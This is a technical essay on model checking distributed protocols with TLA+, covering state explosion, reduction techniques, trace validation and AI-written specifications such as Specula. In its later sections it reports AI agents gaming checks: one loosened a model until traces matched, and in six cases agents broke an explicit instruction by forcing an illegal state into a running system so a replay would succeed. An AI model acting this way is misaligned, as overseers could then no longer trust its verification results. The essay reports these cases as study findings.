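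Much of the work was in making the description precise. It used one symbol, Q, for the quorum of followers that supports the leader, but Q stood for different sets of followers in different places, depending on which message they had sent. The model needed a separate variable for each set. The description also dealt mainly with the case where everything goes well, so the researchers had to work out what happens if a server fails between two messages. Like Zab, the model takes the choice of leader as given.

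TLC found two invariant violations in the preliminary version of the model. One came from confusing the different quorums. The other concerned a follower that rejoins after the leader has written a transaction to its own log but before it has sent it to the others. The researchers' corrections to both matched what ZooKeeper's code already did, so the errors were in a reasonable reading of the published design, not in the deployed service. Someone implementing ZooKeeper from the description alone could well have made the same mistakes.

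The researchers then checked the corrected model on an ordinary desktop computer with 16 GB of memory, allowing at most 24 hours and 100 GB of disk space for each run. They set four bounds: the numbers of servers, transactions, timeouts and restarts. Some of the results, all with two transactions:

| Servers | Timeouts | Restarts | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 26,865 | 4 seconds |
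| 3 | 1 | 1 | 84,543,312 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 245,606,642 | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1,721,643,089 | unfinished after 24 hours |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 79,475,010 | 1 hour 38 minutes |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1,599,588,210 | unfinished after 24 hours |

None of the runs found a violation or filled the disk, but time limited how much they could cover. Of 14 exhaustive searches, 11 finished. The researchers tested three larger settings, including both with five servers, only by random simulation.

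Ouyang and colleagues say the results gave them a high level of confidence in the model. They rely on the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most errors show up in small instances, and ZooKeeper's bug reports suggest that five servers are enough to trigger most violations. This is a reasonable argument for limiting the number of servers, but I am less sure about limiting the number of failures, because none of the completed searches with three servers allowed more than two timeouts and restarts in total. The double vote in Raft requires two timeouts and a restart, so a search of the Raft model with the same limit would have missed it.

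### Finding a 35-step error at Amazon

Amazon's engineers found errors in designs that they were about to rely on. The designer of DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres, had already tested the code with simulated network faults and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by Amazon engineers, recounts that he then wrote a TLA+ model of the replication algorithm in a couple of weeks and ran TLC on ten machines.

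TLC found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, interleaved with other work, could lose data. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the error, and the designer was convinced that more reviews and tests would not have found it.

A checker can also help with repairs, as another case in the article shows. A different algorithm had a bug that came to light only after months of testing. An engineer who had just learned TLA+ modelled the algorithm, and TLC found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when the engineer added it to the model, TLC reached the same problem by another route. A stronger fix passed the check.

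These are the company's own accounts of its successes, and the article doesn't report how many models produced no findings. It does acknowledge that the engineers did not know whether their code correctly implemented the designs they had checked.

The article also says that engineers learned TLA+ in two to three weeks. But Brooker and Desai's later paper, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, reports that many engineers outside the first teams struggled with the language. Since 2019, Amazon has developed P, a language closer to ordinary programming, in which engineers describe a system as a set of state machines that exchange messages. The team behind the S3 storage service used P to remove several design errors before S3 began to guarantee that a read always returns the latest write.

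### Why few checks cover termination

Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich (2026), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, surveyed the verification of more than 20 consensus protocols, from Raft to the protocols behind several blockchains. Many results come from proofs rather than state-space searches. Nearly all the works cover safety, but only about 30% address liveness.

The election model shows why termination is harder. TLC would quickly find a loop in which a candidate keeps resending a request and the network keeps losing it. Engineers exclude such loops with a fairness assumption, for example that a message sent repeatedly eventually arrives.

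Split votes are harder to check. If A, B and C all time out together, each votes for itself and nobody wins, and this can repeat in every later term. Because the term number keeps rising, the execution never returns to an earlier state, so a search for loops can't find it. Bounding the number of terms only cuts the execution short.

Raft makes repeated split votes unlikely by choosing each server's timeout at random, for instance between 150 and 300 milliseconds, so that one server usually starts an election well before the others. A model in which timers can run out at any moment omits this random spacing. Its safety result therefore covers any timing, but the model lacks the mechanism that lets elections finish.

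Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash. Any proof of termination must therefore assume something about timing or chance. Bondarev and colleagues cite this as a main reason for the gap, along with the difficulty of expressing random choices in standard model checkers.

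Explicit search can still find liveness errors. While engineers were refining a model of Tendermint Fastsync, a protocol that lets a blockchain node catch up with the others, TLC found an execution in which the node never finishes catching up. However, TLC did not finish the more complex liveness checks within its 24-hour limit.

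## How many participants can the search handle?

An explicit-state search of a consensus protocol usually runs out of time or memory between four and ten participants, according to the survey by Bondarev and colleagues. This happens because the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the model, a problem known as state explosion.

The termination-detection model of Konnov and colleagues has 4,097 states with four nodes. With six nodes and the same limit on waiting messages, TLC found 262,145. Each extra node multiplies the number of states by eight, so ten nodes would have more than a billion.

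That model only describes what termination detection should achieve. Models of actual algorithms grow faster because each state contains more variables. In Safra's algorithm, a token travels round a ring of nodes and adds up the number of messages each node has sent minus the number it has received. The state also includes the token's position, colour and total, and a colour and a counter for each node. TLC found 1.3 million states for three nodes in 42 seconds, and 219 million for four nodes in about 50 minutes. Konnov and colleagues call a search with six nodes "hopeless".

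Other parts of a model multiply the states too. Take four agents with a separate message queue from each agent to each of the others:

- **Channels:** there are 12 queues. Ten agents would need 90.
- **Capacity and message types:** a queue that holds up to three messages of five types can have 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 different contents, so 12 queues have about $2 \times 10^{26}$ combinations. If each queue holds only one message, there are about 2.2 billion.
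- **Retries:** a counter from zero to three for each agent multiplies the total by up to 256.
- **Faults:** if each agent can be running or crashed, the total can grow by another factor of 16.

These are upper limits, since most protocols reach only a small part of the combinations, but measured growth can also be steep. *Compositional Model Checking of Consensus Protocols Specified in TLA+ via Interaction-Preserving Abstraction* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports checks of Raft with three servers and a single term. The search took about two and a half minutes with one client command, just over an hour with two, and 19 hours with three.

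A faster checker would not solve the problem in general. Dantas and colleagues point out that checking one agent's model takes polynomial time, while checking several together is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems. Several remedies exist, but each works only under certain conditions.

### Bounds

The simplest remedy is a state constraint, which limits how far the search goes. The termination-detection model, for example, sets a limit of three waiting messages at each node.

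If a bounded search finds an invariant violation, the counterexample is always a real execution of the model. Bounds are riskier for liveness properties because they can cut off an endless execution, such as repeated split votes in Raft. TLC may likewise miss that two agents are making no progress if they keep sending messages that neither reads.

A bound excludes no real behavior if the running system enforces it. For example, if each queue actually holds at most three messages and a sender must wait when the queue is full, the model should contain the same waiting rule instead of a state constraint. Otherwise, the search could miss a deadlock in which two agents each wait for space in the other's full queue.

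### Interchangeable participants

Symmetry reduction treats states as the same if they differ only in the names of interchangeable participants. *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+* (Vanlightly, 2024) uses the example of two counters that each go from zero to two, which gives nine combinations. "First counter 1, second counter 0" is equivalent to "first counter 0, second counter 1", and merging all such pairs leaves six states.

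With $n$ interchangeable participants, the number of states can fall by a factor of up to $n!$, the number of ways to rearrange them. The reduction is usually smaller because some rearrangements leave a state unchanged. The six-node termination-detection model would shrink from 262,145 states to 1,717, a factor of about 153 rather than $6! = 720$.

Symmetry reduction is sound only if swapping two participants changes neither the possible steps nor the property being checked. Miller, Donaldson and Calder illustrate this in *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking* with two processes that take turns using a resource. The reduced search gives the right answer for "the two processes never use the resource at the same time", because swapping the processes leaves that claim unchanged. But it can pass the false claim "process 2 never uses the resource", because it may check only the state in which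 process 1 uses the resource and treat the state in which process 2 does as equivalent.

TLC's documentation, *Model Values and Symmetry*, warns that TLC does not test whether participants declared symmetric are interchangeable, and that a wrong declaration can hide errors. It also advises against using symmetry when checking liveness properties, because TLC may miss errors or report ones that don't exist.

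Symmetry reduction can also take more time than it saves, because TLC has to consider every rearrangement. In one of Vanlightly's models, with six nodes and six counters, it cut the number of states from 15,625 to 210. But TLC took five minutes to start, while the full search without symmetry reduction took 20 seconds.

Symmetry reduction does not help with Safra's algorithm. One node starts each round of the token and the others have fixed places in the ring, so no two nodes are interchangeable.

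### Steps whose order does not matter

Partial-order reduction skips some interleavings of independent steps. Two steps are independent if neither can enable or prevent the other and both orders lead to the same state. Misra and Roy (2009), in *Techniques for Distributed Reachability Analysis with Partial Order and Symmetry based Reductions*, note that $n$ independent steps can run in $n!$ orders, which together pass through $2^n$ states, but that exploring a single order with $n+1$ states may be enough. For ten steps, that means 11 states instead of 1,024.

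At each state, the checker explores only some of the possible steps and postpones the rest. For invariants, three conditions make this sound:

- No step that could affect a chosen step, or be affected by it, can happen before one of the chosen steps.
- The chosen steps don't change anything that the invariant mentions.
- The search doesn't postpone any step forever.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose agent A publishes a report and agent B posts a link to it, without waiting for each other. Both orders end in the same state. But if the invariant requires every posted link to lead to an existing report, it is violated only when B goes first. A checker that tried only the order with A first would miss the error.

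The third condition matters when an agent polls for new work in a loop. The polling may be independent of everything else, but a checker that always chose it would repeat the loop and never explore the other agents' steps.

SPIN uses partial-order reduction to search fewer states. In PlusCal, an engineer can achieve some of the same reduction by hand, by putting several steps that use only one participant's private variables under a single label. According to Miller and colleagues, partial-order reduction can turn exponential growth in the number of states into polynomial growth in some systems, but it doesn't help if every step depends on every other.

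### Checking one module at a time

Compositional checking divides the model into modules and checks each in detail against simplified versions of the others. Gu and colleagues split Raft into log replication, voting and a preliminary vote. When TLC checks log replication, a single step that appoints an eligible leader can replace the exchange of votes.

A simplified module must change everything the other modules can observe exactly as the original does. To identify what they can observe, the engineer looks for variables that more than one module depends on, directly or through other variables. In Raft these include the term and the log. The engineer can leave out the module's other internal details.

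Gu and colleagues prove that if every partly simplified model follows the fully simplified one step by step, then the original does too. Any invariant that holds in the fully simplified model therefore holds in the original.

These are some of their results for Raft with three servers:

| Terms | Commands | Whole model | Modules, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 minutes 25 seconds | 14 seconds |
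| 1 | 2 | 1 hour 4 minutes | 34 seconds |
| 1 | 3 | 19 hours 13 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | unfinished after 100 hours | 22 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | unfinished after 200 hours | 46 hours |

The saving was much smaller for ParallelRaft, a related protocol from Alibaba's database. In the runs where both methods finished, checking by module was only two to three times faster. One likely reason is that the replication module left little to simplify, so the researchers merged it with another module.

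All these models have three servers, so the method allowed longer and more complicated executions but was not tested on larger groups. The engineer also has to do some of the work, because TLC can't check the step-by-step correspondence directly.

### Constraints instead of states

*TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* (Konnov, Kukovec and Tran) introduced Apalache as the first symbolic model checker for TLA+. A single constraint such as "the queue holds at least one message" covers infinitely many states, so Apalache can check the termination-detection model without a bound on waiting messages. With four nodes and executions of up to ten steps, the check takes less than a minute.

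It still needs its bound on the length of executions, and it becomes much slower as the number of nodes or steps increases.

Solver-based methods can handle more participants, but the gain is modest. Bondarev and colleagues report that SPIN could check agreement in one family of consensus protocols for only three processes, while solver-based methods reached eight to eleven. For Tendermint Fastsync, Apalache found errors in ten minutes, while TLC did not finish.

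### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant removes the need to explore executions at all. It has to meet three conditions:

- It holds in every initial state.
- If it holds in a state, it also holds after any possible step from that state.
- It implies the safety condition of interest.

The first two conditions guarantee that it holds in every reachable state, however long the execution.

Most safety conditions are not inductive on their own. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis, 2022) gives a small example. Clients can take a lock if it is marked as free, and they mark it as free again when they return it. The safety condition is that no two clients hold the same lock.

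In a state where client A holds a lock that is marked as free, the safety condition is true because only one client holds the lock. Client B can then take the lock too, which makes the safety condition false. The protocol never reaches the first state, but the second condition applies to all states that satisfy the invariant, including unreachable ones.

The solution is to add the condition that nobody holds a lock marked as free. The argument then works for any number of clients. If a client takes a free lock, nobody else held it, so exactly one client holds it afterwards. If a client returns a lock, nobody else held it, so nobody holds it once it is marked as free.

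A computer can check an inductive invariant for large groups because it only has to consider one step at a time. Apalache confirmed one for the termination-detection model with 100 nodes in 20 seconds. TLC would have had to visit about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, even with at most three messages waiting at each node.

A check for 100 nodes still covers only that number. To cover every number of nodes, Konnov and colleagues used TLAPS, which checks proofs about TLA+ models. They started from an invariant that Edsger Dijkstra had already published for Safra's algorithm. Their proof that it is inductive was about 230 lines long and took one day, although they left some elementary facts about sums unproved.

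Finding the invariant is often the hardest part. Schultz and colleagues automated the search with a tool called endive, which generates thousands of candidate conditions at random and uses TLC to discard those that fail in a small instance. It then adds the candidates that rule out the most counterexamples to the second condition. The tool found inductive invariants for 25 of 29 test protocols and for a Raft-based protocol of industrial complexity. No method can succeed for every protocol, but recent progress in automated proof should make this approach much more practical.

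### From three participants to thirty

A search that finds no error with three participants doesn't rule out one with thirty. In one experiment, Konnov and colleagues changed Safra's algorithm so that the token takes on the colour of the last node it visited, even if it had already picked up a warning colour from an earlier node. The changed algorithm is correct for up to three nodes, and TLC finds the error only with four or more.

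Searching a finite model can in principle settle whether thirty participants can reach an error, although the search would take far too long. No single method can settle this for every number of participants, even if each participant has only finitely many states. Apt and Kozen proved this in 1986, as *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) recounts. Roughly speaking, the participants can serve as the memory cells of a simulated computer, so a larger group can run a longer computation. Deciding whether a group of any size can reach an error would then mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

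Restricted kinds of systems are easier to check. Some have a cutoff, a number of participants such that a protocol that is correct at that size is also correct at every larger size. Rings of identical participants that pass round a token carrying no information can have one. For these rings, *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) gives a cutoff of two if the property concerns only a single participant and its assumptions about its surroundings. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) gives a cutoff of $2k$ for properties that compare $k$ participants in a ring. It also shows that some combinations of network shape and property have no cutoff.

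A small change to a protocol can determine whether it can be checked for every group size. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) studies any number of identical processes that can raise and lower shared counters and test whether a counter is zero. In general, it is undecidable whether some group size lets a process reach a given state. The problem becomes decidable, and takes fairly little computation, if there is only one counter or if the processes can't test for zero. A rule such as "publish the result when no tasks are left" is a test for zero, so even simple coordination can fall into the undecidable class.

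Adding a leader can also change the difficulty drastically, as *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) notes.

Consensus protocols often fit a model called a threshold automaton, which counts how many participants are at each point in the protocol without distinguishing between them. Participants move on when they have received enough messages. A solver can then treat the number of participants as an unknown. Researchers used this method to verify the Red Belly blockchain protocol for any number of participants, provided fewer than a third are faulty.

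Large protocols make these models unwieldy too. In *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms*, Eichler and Jacobs (2026) replace a sub-protocol with one step that all participants take together. This makes the general problem undecidable again, but their procedure gives a definite answer if the number of joint steps has a fixed limit.

Outside these classes, engineers rely on the small-scope hypothesis. Schultz and colleagues provide some evidence for it, since all the invariants that endive found in small instances also held for every size. But most of the protocols they tested were simple benchmarks, and the error in Safra's algorithm shows that even a difference of one participant can matter. A sensible practice is to increase the number of participants until the search becomes too slow, then run random simulations with more. Konnov and colleagues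 planted six errors in Safra's algorithm, and simulations with seven nodes found each of them in most runs of two to three seconds.

### Which remedies suit agents?

Most of this research concerns conventional systems, so applying it to agents takes some judgment. Bounds seem the easiest remedy to transfer. Agent teams are often small and fixed in size, and the program that runs them can limit retries and queue lengths. If the model has the same limits and is small enough to search exhaustively, the search covers the team at its actual size, without extrapolating from a smaller one.

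Symmetry is less promising, because agents usually have different roles. In a team with one planner, one reviewer and four programmers, only the programmers might be interchangeable, so symmetry can reduce the number of states by a factor of at most 24, rather than the 720 possible if all six agents were interchangeable. Agents with different prompts, such as one instructed to write tests and another to write documentation, are still interchangeable in the model if the protocol gives them the same permissions and the model allows either to take any permitted action at any time. A rule that the agent with the lowest number goes first would break the symmetry.

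Partial-order reduction suits agents that mostly work on separate files. If they all write to one shared store with a single version number, every write affects whether another agent's write succeeds, so few steps are independent. Giving each entry its own version number would make writes to different entries independent, unless the invariant relates those entries.

Compositional checking could work well where agents use conventional services. Gu and colleagues point out that other modules depend only on how a lock service responds to requests, however complicated its internals are. A model of the agents can therefore treat taking a lock as one step, even if the service runs Raft on five servers. Separating the agents from each other is harder if they exchange free text that can influence any later decision.

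Inductive invariants look most useful for large groups. They don't require the agents to be identical, because the proof covers each kind of action the protocol permits rather than each agent. The lock proof above holds for thirty agents with thirty different prompts, as long as none of them can take a lock except through those actions.

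## How do engineers know that the model matches the code?

A model checker examines only the model, so its result applies to the running program only if the program does nothing that the model rules out. Real programs often violate this condition. Lim points out that Raft has a handwritten proof, a model check and a machine-checked proof. Yet engineers at Antithesis, which sells software testing, have found bugs in every major Raft implementation they tested. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) attributes these bugs to programmers who deviate from the protocol's assumptions, redesign parts of it for speed or add unverified extensions.

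*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a typical redesign for speed. ZooKeeper's code splits a step that happens all at once in the Zab protocol into several concurrent operations, and other operations can run between them. A model of the protocol alone lacks those interleavings, so even an exhaustive search of it can't find errors that occur in them.

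The gap is easy to state exactly. Let $C$ be the set of executions that the code can produce, described in the model's variables. Let $S$ be the set that the model allows, and $P$ the set in which the invariant always holds. The checker shows, within its bounds, that $S \subseteq P$. To conclude that the code is safe, one also needs

$$C \subseteq S.$$

Engineers can also try to prove that the model matches the code. Merz (2025), in *Trace Validation for TLA+*, calls such proofs "tedious, if possible at all", because a program contains far more detail than its model and divides its work into different steps. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three systems even though the implementations had machine-checked proofs, and some of the bugs crashed servers.

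*TLA+'s sudden rise to stardom* (2026), a post on the distributed systems blog Metadata, says the gap between model and code is a big part of why so few engineers used TLA+ for so long. Engineers who want to close that gap usually test whether the model allows every behavior of the code ($C \subseteq S$) instead of proving it.

### Trace validation

A trace is a record of one execution. Trace validation asks whether the model allows what the code did in that execution. Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues (2024), in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*, outline the method, which in practice goes roughly like this:

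1. Engineers instrument the code, which means adding logging statements at the points that correspond to the model's steps. Each statement records the name of the step and some of the values involved.
2. They run the system, and each machine writes its own log.
3. A program merges these logs into a single sequence of events.
4. The engineers write a short extra specification that maps each event to an action of the model, and each recorded value to a variable.
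5. TLC searches for an execution of the model that matches the whole sequence.

The lost update example shows how code can differ from the model. In the repaired model, the store accepts a write only if the version number x still has the value that the writer read. Suppose a programmer implements this as a comparison followed by a separate write, and in one test run another write happens between the two steps.

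| Event in the log | Matching state of the model |
|---|---|
| A reads 0 | x is 0, A has read 0 |
| B reads 0 | x is 0, both have read 0 |
| The store accepts A's write, x becomes 1 | x is 1, A has finished, B has read 0 |
| The store accepts B's write, x becomes 1 | none |

In the model, the store must reject B's write because x is no longer 0, so TLC can't get past the fourth event. The engineer can't tell from this mismatch alone whether the code or the model is wrong, but knows where to look.

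The result depends on what the log contains. The same faulty run would have passed if the programmer had logged only that the store accepted a write from A and then one from B. TLC can fill in whatever the log leaves out, and the model allows two accepted writes if B reads after A has written.

Because of these omissions, one log usually fits a whole set $T$ of possible executions, and the test is whether $T$ and $S$ share at least one member. Depth-first search suits this test better than breadth-first search because it can stop as soon as it finds one way of filling the gaps that fits the whole log. Metadata's *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025) reports that switching to depth-first search cut the time for one trace from an hour to under a second.

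That trace came from Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a platform with its own consensus protocol. Decentralized Thoughts' *Reasoning about Distributed Protocols with Smart Casual Verification* (2025) explains that the team got its traces by running its existing tests. The main difficulty was that the code and the specification divided the work into steps of different sizes, so events and actions didn't match one to one. The team solved this and added trace validation to the checks that run automatically as the code changes. CCF's engineers later applied the method to a second specification, about what clients may observe, in roughly one engineer-week with little help from specialists.

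### What a matching trace leaves open

Trace validation tests only some members of $C$, and the rest may still fall outside $S$. If no test runs a code path, that path produces no events to compare. *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, a May 2026 article from SIGOPS, a professional society for operating-systems researchers, gives an example from a lock in the Asterinas operating system. One action had no data because the test never called the corresponding function.

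Some engineers collect traces from live systems to cover more cases. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes how the monitoring company Datadog constantly compares its production systems with TLA+ specifications. The company says this exposed a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed. Production traffic produces more unusual timings than a test suite, but its traces, like tests, cover only executions that have already happened.

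A model can also match the code because it leaves out too much. If the model represents a server's log only by its length and the term of its last entry, a trace can't test an action that reads an entry in the middle.

A more basic weakness of trace validation is that a model that allows every behavior matches every trace. Trace validation cannot detect this problem because it checks only whether the model allows the recorded runs.

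### Replaying a counterexample against the code

Replay goes in the opposite direction. TLC finds a violation in the model, and the engineer tries to make the code take the same steps. To reproduce the original lost update, the engineer only has to make B pause between its read and its write until A has written.

If engineers replay a counterexample on the code and it reaches the bad state, the bug is real, and the replay can then test whether a later fix works. If the code doesn't reach that state, the model may allow something that the code rules out, or the engineers may have failed to control the timing. The TLA+ documentation page *Trace validation* reports that engineers at CCF translated counterexamples into inputs by hand and found this straightforward.

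In *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025), Drobnjaković, Kuprešanin and colleagues run a blockchain client in a deterministic simulator and check traces generated by the model against the client, and vice versa. This is useful for blockchains because several independently written clients have to follow the same protocol, and a disagreement between them can split the chain permanently.

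### When AI writes the model

Experts used to need months or years to model a real system. Language models can write a TLA+ specification far faster, but for a while they tended to describe the wrong thing. In the SIGOPS article, researchers asked Claude to specify the Raft code in etcd, a widely used store for configuration data. The result looked polished and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the specification from the Raft paper's appendix and had little to do with etcd.

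Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark to detect this. It contains eleven systems, from a simple lock of about 200 lines to ZooKeeper's leader election with more than 5,000, and applies four tests to each specification:

- Is it valid TLA+?
- Can TLC run it without errors?
- Does it match traces of the real code?
- Does it satisfy the invariants that the system should satisfy?

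Language models from 2025 did well on the small lock but poorly on implementations of Raft. In May 2026, SIGOPS found that models still averaged about 46% on matching traces and 41% on invariants, though their syntax was nearly perfect.

A Claude Sonnet model wrote a specification of ZooKeeper's leader election that did not match the code. A ZooKeeper server stores one vote for each peer, so a new vote overwrites the old one. Claude used a common textbook pattern that adds every vote to a growing set, which allowed states with two votes from the same peer. ZooKeeper never enters such states, so a violation found in one would be a false alarm.

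The other mistake did the reverse. When a ZooKeeper server receives a vote from a later round, it moves to that round and then processes the vote. In Claude's version, a server could process only votes from its own round or earlier ones, so a server in round 1 could not process a vote from round 2. That situation arises in every election, and a search of this model would miss any error that follows it.

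Scores had risen sharply by July. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the same four tests to specifications of five other systems. They compared Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with their own system, Specula, which is built on Claude Code. All the July results used the model Claude Opus 4.8.

| Author of the specification | Valid syntax | Runs in TLC | Matches traces | Satisfies invariants |
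|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven language models, May 2026 | nearly 100% for most | 30% to 92% | 46% on average | 41% on average |
| Claude Code | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Specula | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The May scores are for different systems, so the comparison with them is rough. Specula also got perfect scores for traces and invariants on the benchmark's own tasks. Those scores are less impressive than the bugs it found, because largely the same researchers built both Specula and the benchmark, and Specula repairs its specifications until they pass these kinds of tests.

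### Specula

Specula's agents first read a system's code, documentation, bug reports and revision history, and infer invariants from them. They must cite evidence for each invariant, because a textbook invariant may not apply. For example, Raft requires a majority of servers to store an entry on disk before it counts as committed, but engineers can configure MongoDB to report an entry as committed once a majority holds it in memory. This gives up some durability for speed, so Specula uses a weaker invariant for MongoDB.

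The agents then write a reference model of the code and simplify it for particular scenarios. For instance, to look for reads from an outdated leader, they disable crashes, allow only two read requests and replace the election with a single step.

Next, the agents instrument the code, collect traces and repair the model wherever it fails to match. An agent told to make the traces match can overfit by loosening the model until they do. In Kudu, a storage system that uses Raft, an agent changed the model so that a follower overwrote the end of its log whenever a message arrived. Every trace matched, but in the changed model a delayed message could delete a committed entry. TLC exposed the error because this violated the invariant that servers never disagree about committed entries. The correct repair overwrites entries only if they conflict with the leader's.

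Specula pairs trace validation, which detects models that allow too little, with invariant checking, which detects models that allow too much. A violated invariant can mean that the model is wrong, the invariant is wrong, or the code has a bug. If an agent mistakes a bug for a modelling error, it will tighten the model to exclude the buggy behaviour. Cheng and colleagues expect trace validation to reject that change later, but it can do so only if some trace contains the behaviour, and a rare bug may well not appear in any trace.

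An agent that mistakes a modelling error for a bug will fail to reproduce the violation in the replay. Specula's agents first try the system's public interface, then add pauses between calls, then set up conditions such as a value left behind by a crash, and finally add pauses inside the code. They are not allowed to load an illegal state or change the code's logic.

One such replay concerned libgomp, the library that coordinates parallel threads in programs compiled with GCC. TLC found an order of events in which a thread finishes its task only after all the others have gone to sleep at a barrier, a point where threads wait for one another. The wake-up then fails to record that work is pending, so the threads go back to sleep permanently. With a pause in the right place, the deadlock occurred every time. The bug had been in the code for about five years.

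Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems, 36 distributed and 12 concurrent. Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, and reproduced all 249 in the code. The researchers reported 89 to the developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Model checking exposed 200 of the 249, and the agents noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. Half of the 200 counterexamples had nine steps or fewer. A typical system took under four hours and cost $57.

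A reproduced violation proves that the code breaks an invariant, but an agent wrote that invariant. The developers' confirmations are therefore the strongest evidence that the bugs matter, and the researchers haven't yet reported 160 of the bugs.

The intermediate results also show how much comparing the model with the code contributes. Specula had to repair its model for all 48 systems. When it tried to replay violations against the code, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from mistakes in the model or the invariants.

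Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that none of this gives a formal guarantee. The agents may leave out a behaviour or overlook a property, and a bug that depends on the omission will stay hidden.

### Proofs about two Raft libraries

In November 2026, Antithesis modeled the Raft libraries of etcd and HashiCorp and tested the code against the models. The following is the company's own account. Claude Fable 5.2 inferred TLA+ models from the code, and people reviewed the safety properties and advised on which features and scenarios to include. The engineers then alternated between model checking, proof attempts and tests of the real code with trace validation. Each method exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model, and the engineers fixed both until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the model.

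The final proofs cover Raft's main safety properties, including that each term has at most one leader, and several extensions, such as snapshots and leadership transfers. The etcd proofs also cover membership changes, which the library deliberately handles differently from the Raft paper.

Antithesis limits its claim to the designs of the two libraries, the features in the models, and versions with its fixes and workarounds. The proofs cover every execution of the models, so $S \subseteq P$ is now proved. The evidence that the code does only what the models allow, $C \subseteq S$, still comes from test runs.

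AI can't yet produce such proofs routinely. In Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs about TLA+ specifications of real systems, the best language model proved 44.3% of the 70 hardest targets. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing what to model and what to require of it.

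Engineers can also prove properties of the compiled program directly, without a separate model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries this way. But Antithesis notes that this work covers only single-threaded code, so it leaves out the interleavings that coordination protocols must handle.

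### Why agents are harder to match

All these methods assume that the code has a fixed transition relation, a rule that determines which steps are possible from each state. Because this rule changes only when somebody changes the code, a matching trace is also evidence about future runs, and engineers can repeat the test after each change.

An agent's behaviour changes with its prompt, its context and the version of its language model. A model of the protocol might record that agent A holds a lock and has read version 3 of a file, but the agent acts on thousands of words that the protocol model leaves out. Two runs that are identical in the protocol model can therefore continue differently. A thousand traces in which the agent took the lock before writing show that it usually does so, but they are much weaker evidence of what it will do after reading an unusual file or after its provider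 replaces the language model.

Specula provides a small example, since its own workers are agents. When the researchers replaced Opus 4.8 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and kept the same instructions, 39 false bugs reached the replay stage. The agents handled 33 of them correctly. In the other six, they violated an explicit instruction by forcing an illegal state into the running system to make the replay succeed. The researchers saw no such violation with Opus 4.8.

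Engineers can still use trace validation and replay on the conventional code around the agents, such as the lock service, the message queues and the program that carries out tool calls. For the agents themselves, $C \subseteq S$ holds only if the model allows every action that this code lets through, including actions no agent has taken yet.

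## How can an unpredictable agent be put into the model?

A model can include a step without specifying its probability. In the Raft model, for example, any message in transit may be delivered, lost or duplicated, and TLC explores each possibility. An agent can be modeled the same way, by specifying every step it could take next without predicting which one it will take. If a reviewing agent approves 999 drafts out of 1,000, the model has one step for approval and one for rejection, and TLC explores what follows from each.

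Such a model is an over-approximation, so it contains executions that no real agent would produce. These are harmless for safety, like the missing clock in the Raft model. But if the model lacks a step that the real agent can take, checking it can miss a safety violation.

### When a result carries over

The exact condition is short enough to state and prove. Let $f$ be a function that turns each state of the real system into a state of the model. A real state includes the agents' entire working memories, while $f$ keeps only what the model has variables for, such as a file's version number and the holder of each lock. Suppose that:

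1. For every initial state $s$ of the real system, $f(s)$ is an initial state of the model.
2. Whenever the real system can go from a reachable state $s$ to a state $t$ in one step, either the model can go from $f(s)$ to $f(t)$ in one step, or $f(s) = f(t)$.

Then any invariant that holds in every reachable state of the model also holds in the real system.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Take any real execution $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$. By condition 1, $f(s_0)$ is an initial state of the model, so it is reachable. Now suppose that $f(s_k)$ is reachable. By condition 2, $f(s_{k+1})$ either equals $f(s_k)$ or follows from it in one model step, so it is reachable too. Every state of the real execution therefore corresponds to a reachable state of the model, and the invariant holds in every reachable state.

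Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, call such a function a refinement mapping. It is practical because an engineer can check both conditions by looking at single states and single steps rather than reasoning about whole executions. Sometimes no such function exists even though the model allows everything the system visibly does. For example, the Raft model keeps a record of past elections that no real server stores. Abadi and Lamport show that, under fairly mild assumptions, one can always obtain a mapping by imagining extra variables in the real system that record its past or anticipate its future.

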